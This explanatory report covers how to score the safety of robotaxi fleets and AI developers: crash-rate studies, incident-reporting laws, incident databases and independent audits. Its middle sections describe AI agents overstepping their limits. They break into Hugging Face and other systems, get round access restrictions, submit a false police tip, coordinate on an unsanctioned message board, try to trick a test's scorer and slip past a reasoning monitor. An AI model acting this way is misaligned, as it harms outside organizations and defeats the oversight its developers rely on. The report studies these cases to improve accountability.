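Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, did this in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study covers about 50 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin up to the end of 2024, and compares Waymo's crash rate with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas and years.

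The two sets of crashes were hard to compare because people don't call the police about every scrape, but Waymo had to report even minor contact to NHTSA. The researchers therefore read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They decided that only 22 percent of 736 crashes from all companies met or might meet that standard. They counted every crash in which an airbag deployed, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not enough.

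Waymo had 64 such crashes in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower. Its vehicles rear-ended others 91 percent less often and were rear-ended 40 percent less often.

Chance cannot explain a gap this large, since the typical random error in a count of 64 is about 8. The researchers' judgment about which crashes to count matters more. If they had counted 100 crashes instead of 64, Waymo's rate would have been 2.0, or 51 percent below the human rate. They would have had to count about 203 to make the rates equal. The conclusion that Waymo crashed less is therefore much more reliable than the 68 percent figure. The result also relies on mileage that Waymo itself reported, much as trucking scores rely on mileage that carriers report.

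Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026. It reports 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.91, a reduction of 82 percent. Waymo raised the benchmark because people do not report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 3.91 × 0.68 = 2.66 and the reduction 73 percent. Waymo also excluded freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most.

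The two comparisons agree that Waymo is safer overall but differ a lot on individual cities:

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes | Waymo: crashes with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 72% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 62% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 79% fewer |

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that its Austin sample was small. The San Francisco results are harder to explain. The studies count different crashes over different periods, but the benchmark may also contribute. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco (0.70) is close to its rate in Phoenix (0.57), while its human benchmark is 7.25 in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix. Most of the difference between Waymo's results for the two cities therefore comes from the human figures. A regulator that rated companies against local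 human drivers would have to set one method for calculating the benchmark, or companies could choose whichever method made them look safest.

Robotaxis also look better on injury counts because they are often empty. Jang found nobody inside in 52 percent of driverless crashes. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28 percent of those involving driverless vehicles and 66 percent of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rises to 44 percent when only vehicles with people inside are counted. Empty cars do reduce injuries, but that doesn't show that the software drives well.

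Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. In 25.3 million miles of driving, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. The figures come from a study that Swiss Re, an insurer, did with Waymo, so they are not independent, but they suggest that the result depends little on which human drivers are used for comparison.

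IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two of Waymo's competitors, but could not calculate crash rates for them without mileage data. The method also requires reading the crash accounts by hand, which Teoh and colleagues call "unsustainable" as fleets grow. Jang used a language model instead, but the crash type it chose matched the one indicated by other parts of the report only 74 percent of the time.

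### California's disengagement reports

California tried to measure safety without waiting for crashes. From 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated vehicles to report their test mileage and disengagements each year. A disengagement occurred when the automated mode shut off because the technology failed, or when the test driver had to take over for safety.

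The second part of that definition required judgment. If a test driver grabbed the wheel as the car approached a double-parked van, the company had to decide whether the car would have hit the van or the driver was just being careful. Only the first case clearly counted as a disengagement, and outsiders had no way to check what the car would have done. A company that told its drivers to take over at the first doubt could therefore report more disengagements than a reckless competitor. The cautious company could improve its figures by telling drivers to wait longer, but that would make testing more dangerous.

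Companies also tested in different places, and a mile on a quiet suburban road is much easier than a mile downtown. The reports left out simulations, private roads, other states and commercial service. Excluding commercial service left out many miles. All companies together drove about 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, while Waymo, which had a permit for commercial service, drove 61.5 million miles there between 2023 and September 2025. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) said the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

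The DMV is phasing in rules, adopted on April 28, 2026, that abolish disengagement reports. Companies must instead report system failures, hard braking during testing, and immobilizations, in which a driverless vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane until a person drives or retrieves it. They must also report their mileage and crashes, whether they are testing or carrying paying passengers. If the DMV publishes each company's mileage, outsiders will be able to calculate California crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

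Hard braking is defined as slowing by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph), at a rate above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A computer can count these events without anyone guessing what would have happened. But braking hard for a child in the road is good driving, and a company could lower its count by programming its cars to brake too gently.

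The DMV had previously learned of immobilizations only from news reports and social media. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's vehicles stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Companies must now report whether several of their vehicles got stuck at once, which can reveal a flaw in the vehicles' shared software.

The new rules also require companies to drive a minimum distance before each new stage of testing or service. The minimum for cars is 50,000 miles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, a driver would have about an 82 percent chance of covering that distance without a police-reportable crash, so a clean record over 50,000 miles is weak evidence of safety, as it is for a one-truck carrier.

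### The company holds the evidence

Police officers and inspectors write most of the records that count against a trucking company. With automated vehicles, the company's own sensors detect the crash, and its staff classify and describe it. This can make the records more complete. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41 percent of those Waymo reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. The police would probably never have heard about most of these.

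It also lets the company decide what the regulator sees first. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Regulators knew a crash had happened, so they could at least ask about it.

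Less dramatic omissions are common. Jang found that 18 percent of the reports that recorded an airbag deployment in a checkbox did not mention it in the written account. In 26 crashes, the points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle. A language model given only the companies' written accounts identified this in seven of these 26 crashes.

The California DMV can also learn of traffic violations through the company. Since 2026, a police officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic law can issue a notice to its manufacturer, which generally has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the rules set no specific penalty for the violation.

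NHTSA compares companies' reports with police reports, news stories and complaints. In May 2026 it rejected proposals for independent verification, partly because checking each report would delay it. The delay is a good reason not to require checks before filing, but NHTSA could audit a random sample of sensor records afterwards. The audits would need to include trips with no reported crash, because checking only a company's reports would not reveal crashes the company left out.

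Companies that deploy other kinds of AI would be harder to check. A car crash leaves damage and often witnesses, but if a chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice, the deployer's logs may be the only record. If a regulator scored companies on the incidents they reported, a company that deleted its logs every night would look safer than one that kept them and searched them for problems.

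## Incident reports from AI developers

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI companies to report certain incidents to a government office. These reports could alert a regulator to a serious problem, but they would be a poor basis for a safety score, because the state laws cover only very severe events and all three laws keep most details from the public. Public lists of AI incidents cover many more events, but they depend largely on what journalists choose to write about.

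### What the laws require

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025 for the most capable general-purpose models; originally August 2026 for most high-risk systems |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of those models; providers of high-risk systems |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" for models; 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems, depending on the harm |
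| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office for models; national authorities for high-risk systems |
| What the public sees | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report from 2028 | Generally no individual reports |

California and New York use nearly the same definition of a "critical safety incident". New York's version, as summarized in *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, covers four kinds of event:

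- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside an evaluation, in a way that increases catastrophic risk

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed one customer, the developer would probably not have to report it under either law.

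The EU's threshold for reporting is much lower. A "serious incident" includes a death or serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Of the three, only the EU covers many companies that don't train frontier models, because its high-risk category includes AI used in hiring and credit decisions. A company that uses such a system must tell the provider about a serious incident. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

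Two law firms disagree about which frontier developers must report incidents in California. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the duty as applying to large frontier developers, while ZwillGen says it applies to all frontier developers. The statute supports ZwillGen's reading. As reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, it provides a channel for incident reports from any "frontier developer" and a separate channel for risk assessments from a "large frontier developer".

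### Why the reports could not feed a score

A California report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not have to include how much people use the model, so a regulator could count a company's incidents but not calculate a rate. Most developers will probably have no critical incidents in most years, and their scores would then be identical.

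The California office knows which company filed each report, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state may share them with the governor, the legislature and other agencies. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so an insurer or a hospital choosing a model cannot look up a developer's incident history.

None of the three laws creates an equivalent of DataQs. California's law lets a developer amend its own report if it learns more. Members of the public can also file reports, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley Austin, but the law doesn't explain how a developer could dispute one. This does little harm while the reports are confidential and nobody calculates a score from them. If the state began using them to rate companies, a competitor could file a false report and the developer would have no formal way to get it removed.

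Developers also have some control over when the deadlines fall. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In the version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025, the 72 hours started when the developer determined that an incident had occurred, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. A developer that investigates slowly could take weeks to reach that conclusion and still report on time.

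The law firm Davis Polk says New York's new AI office will be able to accept federal rules in place of the state's own. If Congress created a national reporting system, a developer might then be able to report each incident once, instead of reporting it to several states that define incidents differently.

### Records built from the news

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the best-known public list, the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a link to an article about a harm or near miss involving AI. Editors decide whether the incident qualifies, give it a number, and file later articles about it under that number. They list the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the people harmed separately, which is better than naming one company when several were involved. A company can submit a response for the database to display, but the editors decide whether to change the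 entry.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, relies on software instead. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor scans news stories, classifies the events they describe as incidents (which did harm) or hazards (which could have), and groups stories about the same event. The software covers far more news than volunteers could read, but it can easily group stories wrongly. For example, a single article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A program might treat these as one event, or list one of them twice if another newspaper described it in different words.

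Even perfect grouping would not make the counts comparable. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents, but journalists write about 20 at the famous company and two at the obscure one. The famous company would look ten times as dangerous. A company's count can also rise because it became more popular, it published a candid report, or a newspaper hired an AI reporter.

These lists are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. A hospital about to install a chatbot could read about other hospitals' failures and test for them without knowing how common they were.

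### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

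This incident is easy to attribute to Anthropic, because it both trained the model and was running it. If a customer had given Claude the same task, a regulator would have to decide how much to blame the customer for letting Claude submit forms on real websites.

Counting the incidents is harder. The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups into four categories. In one, Claude submitted sensitive forms when it should not have. In another, it got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. A database could have one entry for the whole report, one for each category or one for each affected website. Outsiders could not reliably make an entry for each website, because Anthropic left out the organizations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses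 in their systems.

Anthropic said the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the tip, because a spam filter caught it and no detective received it. If it had got through, it could have sent investigators after a false lead. The tip is more like a trucking violation than a crash, so a score that counted only actual harm would leave it out.

The police did not find out for 81 days. Anthropic found the October cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. A useful record would give the dates when the incident happened, when the company discovered it and when the company told those affected. These dates would show how well the company monitors its models and how promptly it discloses incidents. A disclosure deadline that runs from discovery does not cover the time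 before it.

Neither California's law nor New York's appears to require developers to report an incident like this, since nobody died and the risk was far from catastrophic. The public knows about it because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Also in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models. They were apparently looking for a way to do well on the test, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The event should clearly count against OpenAI, because it built the agents, ran the test and had deliberately turned off safeguards that normally restrict such behavior, as Virtualization Review (2026) reports. A carelessly built database could still count it against Hugging Face, the victim.

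OpenAI let outside investigators examine the incident. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, notes that OpenAI itself defined the incident as lasting from July 7 to July 13. If a score counted incidents, a company that could define them this way could report several as one.

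The incident's severity depends on whether one looks at the damage or at the agents' behavior. Virtualization Review reports that checks found the published software packages clean, so the attack apparently did not spread to people who had downloaded them. But hundreds of agents worked together for days to attack a real company, which is alarming even if they did little damage.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in a little over a week after the end of the period it had defined. No one was hurt, so the break-in could fall under California's law only through the category for deceptive models. The investigators found that the agents had tried to trick the software that scored the test. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this test was designed to measure hacking ability. Coverage would then depend on whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe,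 which is debatable.

### Counting incidents or agents

The number of incidents a developer reports depends heavily on what it counts as one incident. Anthropic counts four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. It counted four test runs that attacked the same target as one incident, so the four incidents involved seven runs. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

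If the nine British runs count as one incident, Anthropic has five incidents and OpenAI has one, the Hugging Face incident, so Anthropic looks five times worse. If each run or participating agent counts separately, Anthropic has 16 and OpenAI has about 700, so OpenAI looks 44 times worse. These counts leave out some of each company's incidents, and neither ratio is a fair comparison of their safety. A regulator would have to pick a counting rule before seeing the results, or companies would argue for whichever one favored them.

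FMCSA had a similar problem and chose to count each type of violation only once per inspection. The equivalent for AI might be to count one incident per cause and victim, and to record the number of agents involved as part of the incident's severity. The Hugging Face case would then count as one very serious incident. Counting each agent separately would make little sense, because copies of the same model in the same situation are likely to make the same mistake.

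Responsibility is also less clear in Anthropic's cases than in OpenAI's. According to CyberScoop, an outside partner built all four tests in which Anthropic's models broke into other systems, and the partner's setup error left the machines connected to the internet. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The British institute had connected the model to the internet on purpose and ran it without the safeguards that Anthropic's public models have.

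In trucking, a violation counts against the company the driver was working for that day. Under that rule, the nine British runs would count against the British government, and the score would give Anthropic no reason to fix its model. But if the runs counted in full against Anthropic, developers might stop giving outside testers access to their models. A regulator could require developers to investigate incidents that outside testers provoke, but not count those incidents in the score.

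Judgments about cause can also change. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in its models. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. A database that copied the July explanation and never updated it would now be too favorable to Anthropic. Trucking companies have a strong incentive to correct errors that hurt them, but a scoring system can't count on companies often correcting errors in their own favor, as Anthropic did here.

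### Why the more watchful company looks worse

Suppose two companies each have 10 failures per million sessions. The first detects 80 percent of its failures and reports 8 per million, while the second detects 20 percent and reports 2. The second looks four times safer only because it detects fewer of its failures. Even if the second company's true rate were 30 failures per million, it would report 6 and still look safer than the first. This detection bias also affects crash reports from automated vehicles.

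More data would not help. After a billion sessions, the companies would have reported about 8,000 and 2,000 failures, with typical random errors of only about 89 and 45. The ranking would look almost certain because the margin of error accounts for chance but not for failures nobody noticed. Shrinkage would not help either, because it also adjusts only for chance.

Detection bias also discourages managers who care about the score from buying better monitoring. If the second company bought it and began to detect 80 percent of its failures, its reported rate would quadruple.

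Anthropic's searches show how much the number of incidents found depends on the effort spent looking. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, according to Fortune (2026). The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in those transcripts, dating from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software flagged, and no other incidents of similar severity turned up.

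The searches also give very different rates. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000. Four in 481 million is less than 1 per 100 million, which looks more than 2,000 times safer. Many transcripts in the wider search had little to do with hacking, so the 141,006 runs are a better measure of exposure to this kind of failure. But a company could truthfully publish the rate based on the larger number.

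If a regulator knew each company's detection rate, it could correct for it. In the example, 8 ÷ 0.8 and 2 ÷ 0.2 both give the true rate of 10. But a company may detect some kinds of failure much better than others. Anthropic tested whether new monitoring software, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have caught its first three incidents. The software missed the one that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led the software to treat the target as a simulation. A company that catches 90 percent of trivial failures and 10 percent of serious ones may still have a high overall detection rate.

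### Protecting those who report

People are more likely to report a problem if they won't lose their job or get their company fined for it. California's law forbids developers from retaliating against certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger, and the confidentiality of incident reports protects the companies. Protection goes further in US aviation, where pilots who unintentionally break a rule can generally avoid a penalty if they report it within 10 days to a confidential system run by NASA. Accidents and crimes are excluded. A similar system for AI could collect reports of near misses like the Philadelphia tip, which the state laws don't cover.

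According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The investigators would look for what motivated a model's behavior and how its training produced that motive. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. In-depth investigations would explain incidents better than a four-item government form, but they would be expensive, and a company that controls access can limit what the investigators see.

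The main objection to protecting companies that report incidents is that it can hide harm from people who need to know about it. Someone injured by a model may not learn that the developer had seen the same failure before, and a customer may keep using a model that others have reported. A company could also report a serious failure mainly to escape punishment for it.

Part of the answer is to protect developers from penalties for reporting incidents, including near misses, while still holding them liable if their models injure someone. Developers could also have to tell the victim straight away, even if the public report came later. Describing a security flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers, which justifies some delay in publishing the report but not in telling the affected organization.

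A regulator could also penalize hiding an incident more than reporting it. Suppose an incident counts once in a company's score if the company reports it, and five times if someone else uncovers it. A company that cares only about its score would still hide any incident that had less than a one in five chance of being uncovered. The Philadelphia tip probably had a far lower chance, because the police had it in their own records for 81 days without noticing. For incidents like that, a heavier penalty would do little unless someone outside the company also checked the company's logs.

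## Ratings based on independent audits

An auditor can read a developer's logs and internal test results and interview its staff, much as FMCSA's investigators do at a trucking company. But auditors can assess only what the developer lets them see, and an auditor who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient.

### What an audit can see

Suppose two developers each report no incidents in a year, but one tests its safety filters every week and once postponed a release because they failed a test, while the other has never tested them. An auditor could easily tell the two apart by reading their test results and release decisions. The auditor could also find near misses in the logs, like the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

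Some problems may be visible only during training. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues that a bad tendency can appear partway through training and become hidden before the final version, which is the one outsiders usually test. Apollo examined a training run of OpenAI's o3 that left out safety training. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that in one scenario about breaking a promise, an early version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 40 percent of the time, and a late version 87 percent of the time. Apollo wants outside assessors to see intermediate versions, training data and records of how the developer responded to warning signs.

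Developers don't have to agree to any of this. MINT Research reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked under terms that let them describe what the agents did but not examine how that behavior arose during training.

### What Illinois will require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the audits starting January 1, 2028, for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

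Each of these developers must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it tests for catastrophic risks and protects unreleased models from theft. Once a year, an auditor must check whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and with the related disclosure rules. The duty to report incidents is in a different section of the act, so it's unclear whether the auditor must also check that the developer reported every incident.

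The act sets no minimum standard for how strict a framework must be. A developer that promises one test a year and runs it could therefore get a better report than one that promises weekly tests and often skips them. Breaking its own framework can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, which gives it a reason to promise less. It can also weaken the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

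The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The payment can't depend on the audit's result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. But the act doesn't require a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, or limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

Auditors are entitled to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The developer can require them to read the documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder for anyone to check the auditors' work later.

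The auditor's report must describe the audit's methods, any conflicts of interest and any material failures to comply, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it generally has to explain why. The public can't obtain the unredacted report or the auditor's notes through a records request.

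The act gives a developer that disagrees with the auditor no formal right of reply or appeal. This matters less than it would for a trucking company, because the developer publishes the report itself and can add its own response. It could also defend itself in court if the attorney general sought a penalty. Still, a factual error could stay in the report for a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct such errors but no influence over the conclusions.

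### Four levels of assurance

The Illinois report will be closer to a pass or fail than to a grade, and readers may struggle to tell how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues address the second problem with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier developers.

| Level | Time | Access | What an auditor could confirm | What an auditor could miss | Rough cost |
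|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | One system has no glaring problems | Gaps between policy and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Deeper technical access, samples of logs, full safety documents, interviews across departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
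| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | The company has no large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is complying, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

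A level describes how confident the auditor is in its findings, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are terrible, so a buyer would need to know both the finding and the level. A developer that advertised only "AAL-3" would not be telling customers whether the auditor found its safeguards adequate.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can be misleading. A developer might have a well-guarded public chatbot while its staff use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions. It might also secure its public service but not its training computers, from which thieves could steal a model and run it without the safeguards. An AAL-1 audit of the chatbot would miss both problems.

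They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they did not yet consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 feasible. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, but a $1 million audit would cost only 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest developer that Illinois covers. A clinic that uses a chatbot to book appointments could not afford an audit at even the cheapest level, so audits like these can't be the main way to rate deployers.

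### Whether anyone has tried it

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. No developer appears to have completed an audit at AAL-2 or above. AVERI isn't a standing auditor. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes it as a think tank trying to work out how to make outside audits effective and universal.

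AVERI tested a Google model in the summer of 2026, in a pilot that dealt with one obstacle to audits. An outside tester normally has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them and train on them. If the developer hands over the model instead, the model could be stolen. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google and the tester each put their encrypted material into a sealed part of Google's cloud, so that Google couldn't see the questions and the tester couldn't see the model's weights.

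AVERI used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own questions, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software. OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used only public material, including the 2019 model GPT-2.

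The pilot tested one model and did not audit the company. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no score, so outsiders learned that the method works but not how safe the model is. Flash-Lite was also the cheapest model in its series and about a year old. MINT Research notes that the testers could not inspect all of Google's code, and that Google's own services helped verify that the sealed area was secure. A tester who suspected Google of cheating would still have to trust it somewhat. The encryption added less than 5 percent to the computing needed, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

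### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment there, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

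The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. They left 240 plants under the existing system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59 percent actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This drop is modest, but it shows that honest audits changed what the factories did as well as what the auditors reported. The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment can't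 show which one mattered most.

The Illinois rules are closer to the system that failed in Gujarat than to the one that worked. A developer can't pay extra for a good report, but it can hire a different auditor the next year if it gets a bad one. Even an unpaid auditor may hold back criticism, because the developer also controls access to its models. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and took no payment for the Google pilot, but it accepts free use of models from several of these developers, including Google DeepMind. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested paying auditors from an industry pool, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

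Illinois or another state could adopt that rule fairly easily by assigning auditors from an approved list. Repeat measurement would work for only some parts of an AI audit. A second team can rerun a sample of safety tests on the same version of a model. This may even be easier than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, since a stored model doesn't change from day to day. But deciding whether a company was right to release a model takes judgment, and two honest auditors could disagree.

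The small number of developers is a bigger problem. Other industries often consider an auditor's independence threatened if one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15 percent, and the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies. Few people have the necessary expertise, and many of them have worked for a developer or own shares in one. A random draw could easily pick an auditor with a conflict of interest or no knowledge of biological weapons.

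There are also too few developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment on them. A regulator could repeat it on deployers, using audits much cheaper than AAL-1, to find out whether assigned auditors report more problems than auditors the deployers choose.

### Publishing only the best result

A developer can make a model look better by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. The website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows people answers from two unnamed models and ranks models by votes for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that the site had let a small group of developers, notably Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4.

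In the researchers' simulation, testing just ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the leaderboard's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another would win about 64 percent of their contests. The researchers also submitted their own versions to the live site and found that a developer could gain an advantage even if the versions were identical.

This happens because every score is partly luck. Suppose a developer submits ten copies of the same model, and each score is typically off by 10 points in either direction. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. With 27 copies, it will be about 20 points too high.

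The operator replied that any developer could submit more models, and that one developer testing more than another did not make the site unfair. This reasonably answers a complaint about favoritism, but it does not address the statistical problem, because if every developer submitted 27 versions, all their published scores would be too high.

Newer questions would not fix this either. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* looked at 355,575 contests from 2024 and found that about 75 percent of each day's questions differed significantly from any asked on an earlier day. New questions make it hard for a developer to train on the answers, but the developer can still pick whichever of its versions scored highest by chance.

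Choosing the best of ten versions is good practice in safety testing, provided the developer releases the version it chose. But that version's score from the first round is misleading because it partly reflects luck. To correct for this, an auditor could test the chosen version again with new questions and publish only that result. The auditor could also ask for the results of every version, since a developer that needed 27 attempts to pass may have a less reliable method than one that needed two.

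### Hidden questions that change

Models may behave differently when they detect a test. A more ordinary problem is that test questions leak into training data or become so easy that every model passes. MLCommons (2026) cites a review that scored 26 AI benchmarks on how well they would stay useful over time, with a median score of 5 out of 100.

MLCommons's own safety benchmark, AILuminate, scored 75. According to *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it has 12,000 public practice questions and 12,000 hidden ones in each language, covering 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons plans to replace questions when data show that they no longer separate safer models from less safe ones, rather than on fixed dates. It will judge this partly with item response theory, the exam-scoring method that the National Academies proposed for trucking.

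Hidden questions make a score harder to dispute. A carrier can see each violation in its file, but a developer that takes the official AILuminate test can't see which questions its model failed. MLCommons argues that the large number of questions limits the effect of grading mistakes. That is true for most grades but less so for the highest, "Excellent", which requires a model to answer fewer than 0.1 percent of questions unsafely. On a test of 12,000 questions, that means fewer than 12 unsafe answers, so a model that gave nine could lose the grade if the software wrongly marked three more as unsafe.

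MLCommons could, to some extent, keep its questions secret and still give developers a fair hearing. It could let an independent reviewer see the disputed answers, and show developers the questions it has retired. For now, it offers to investigate if a model's official grade is very different from its practice grade.

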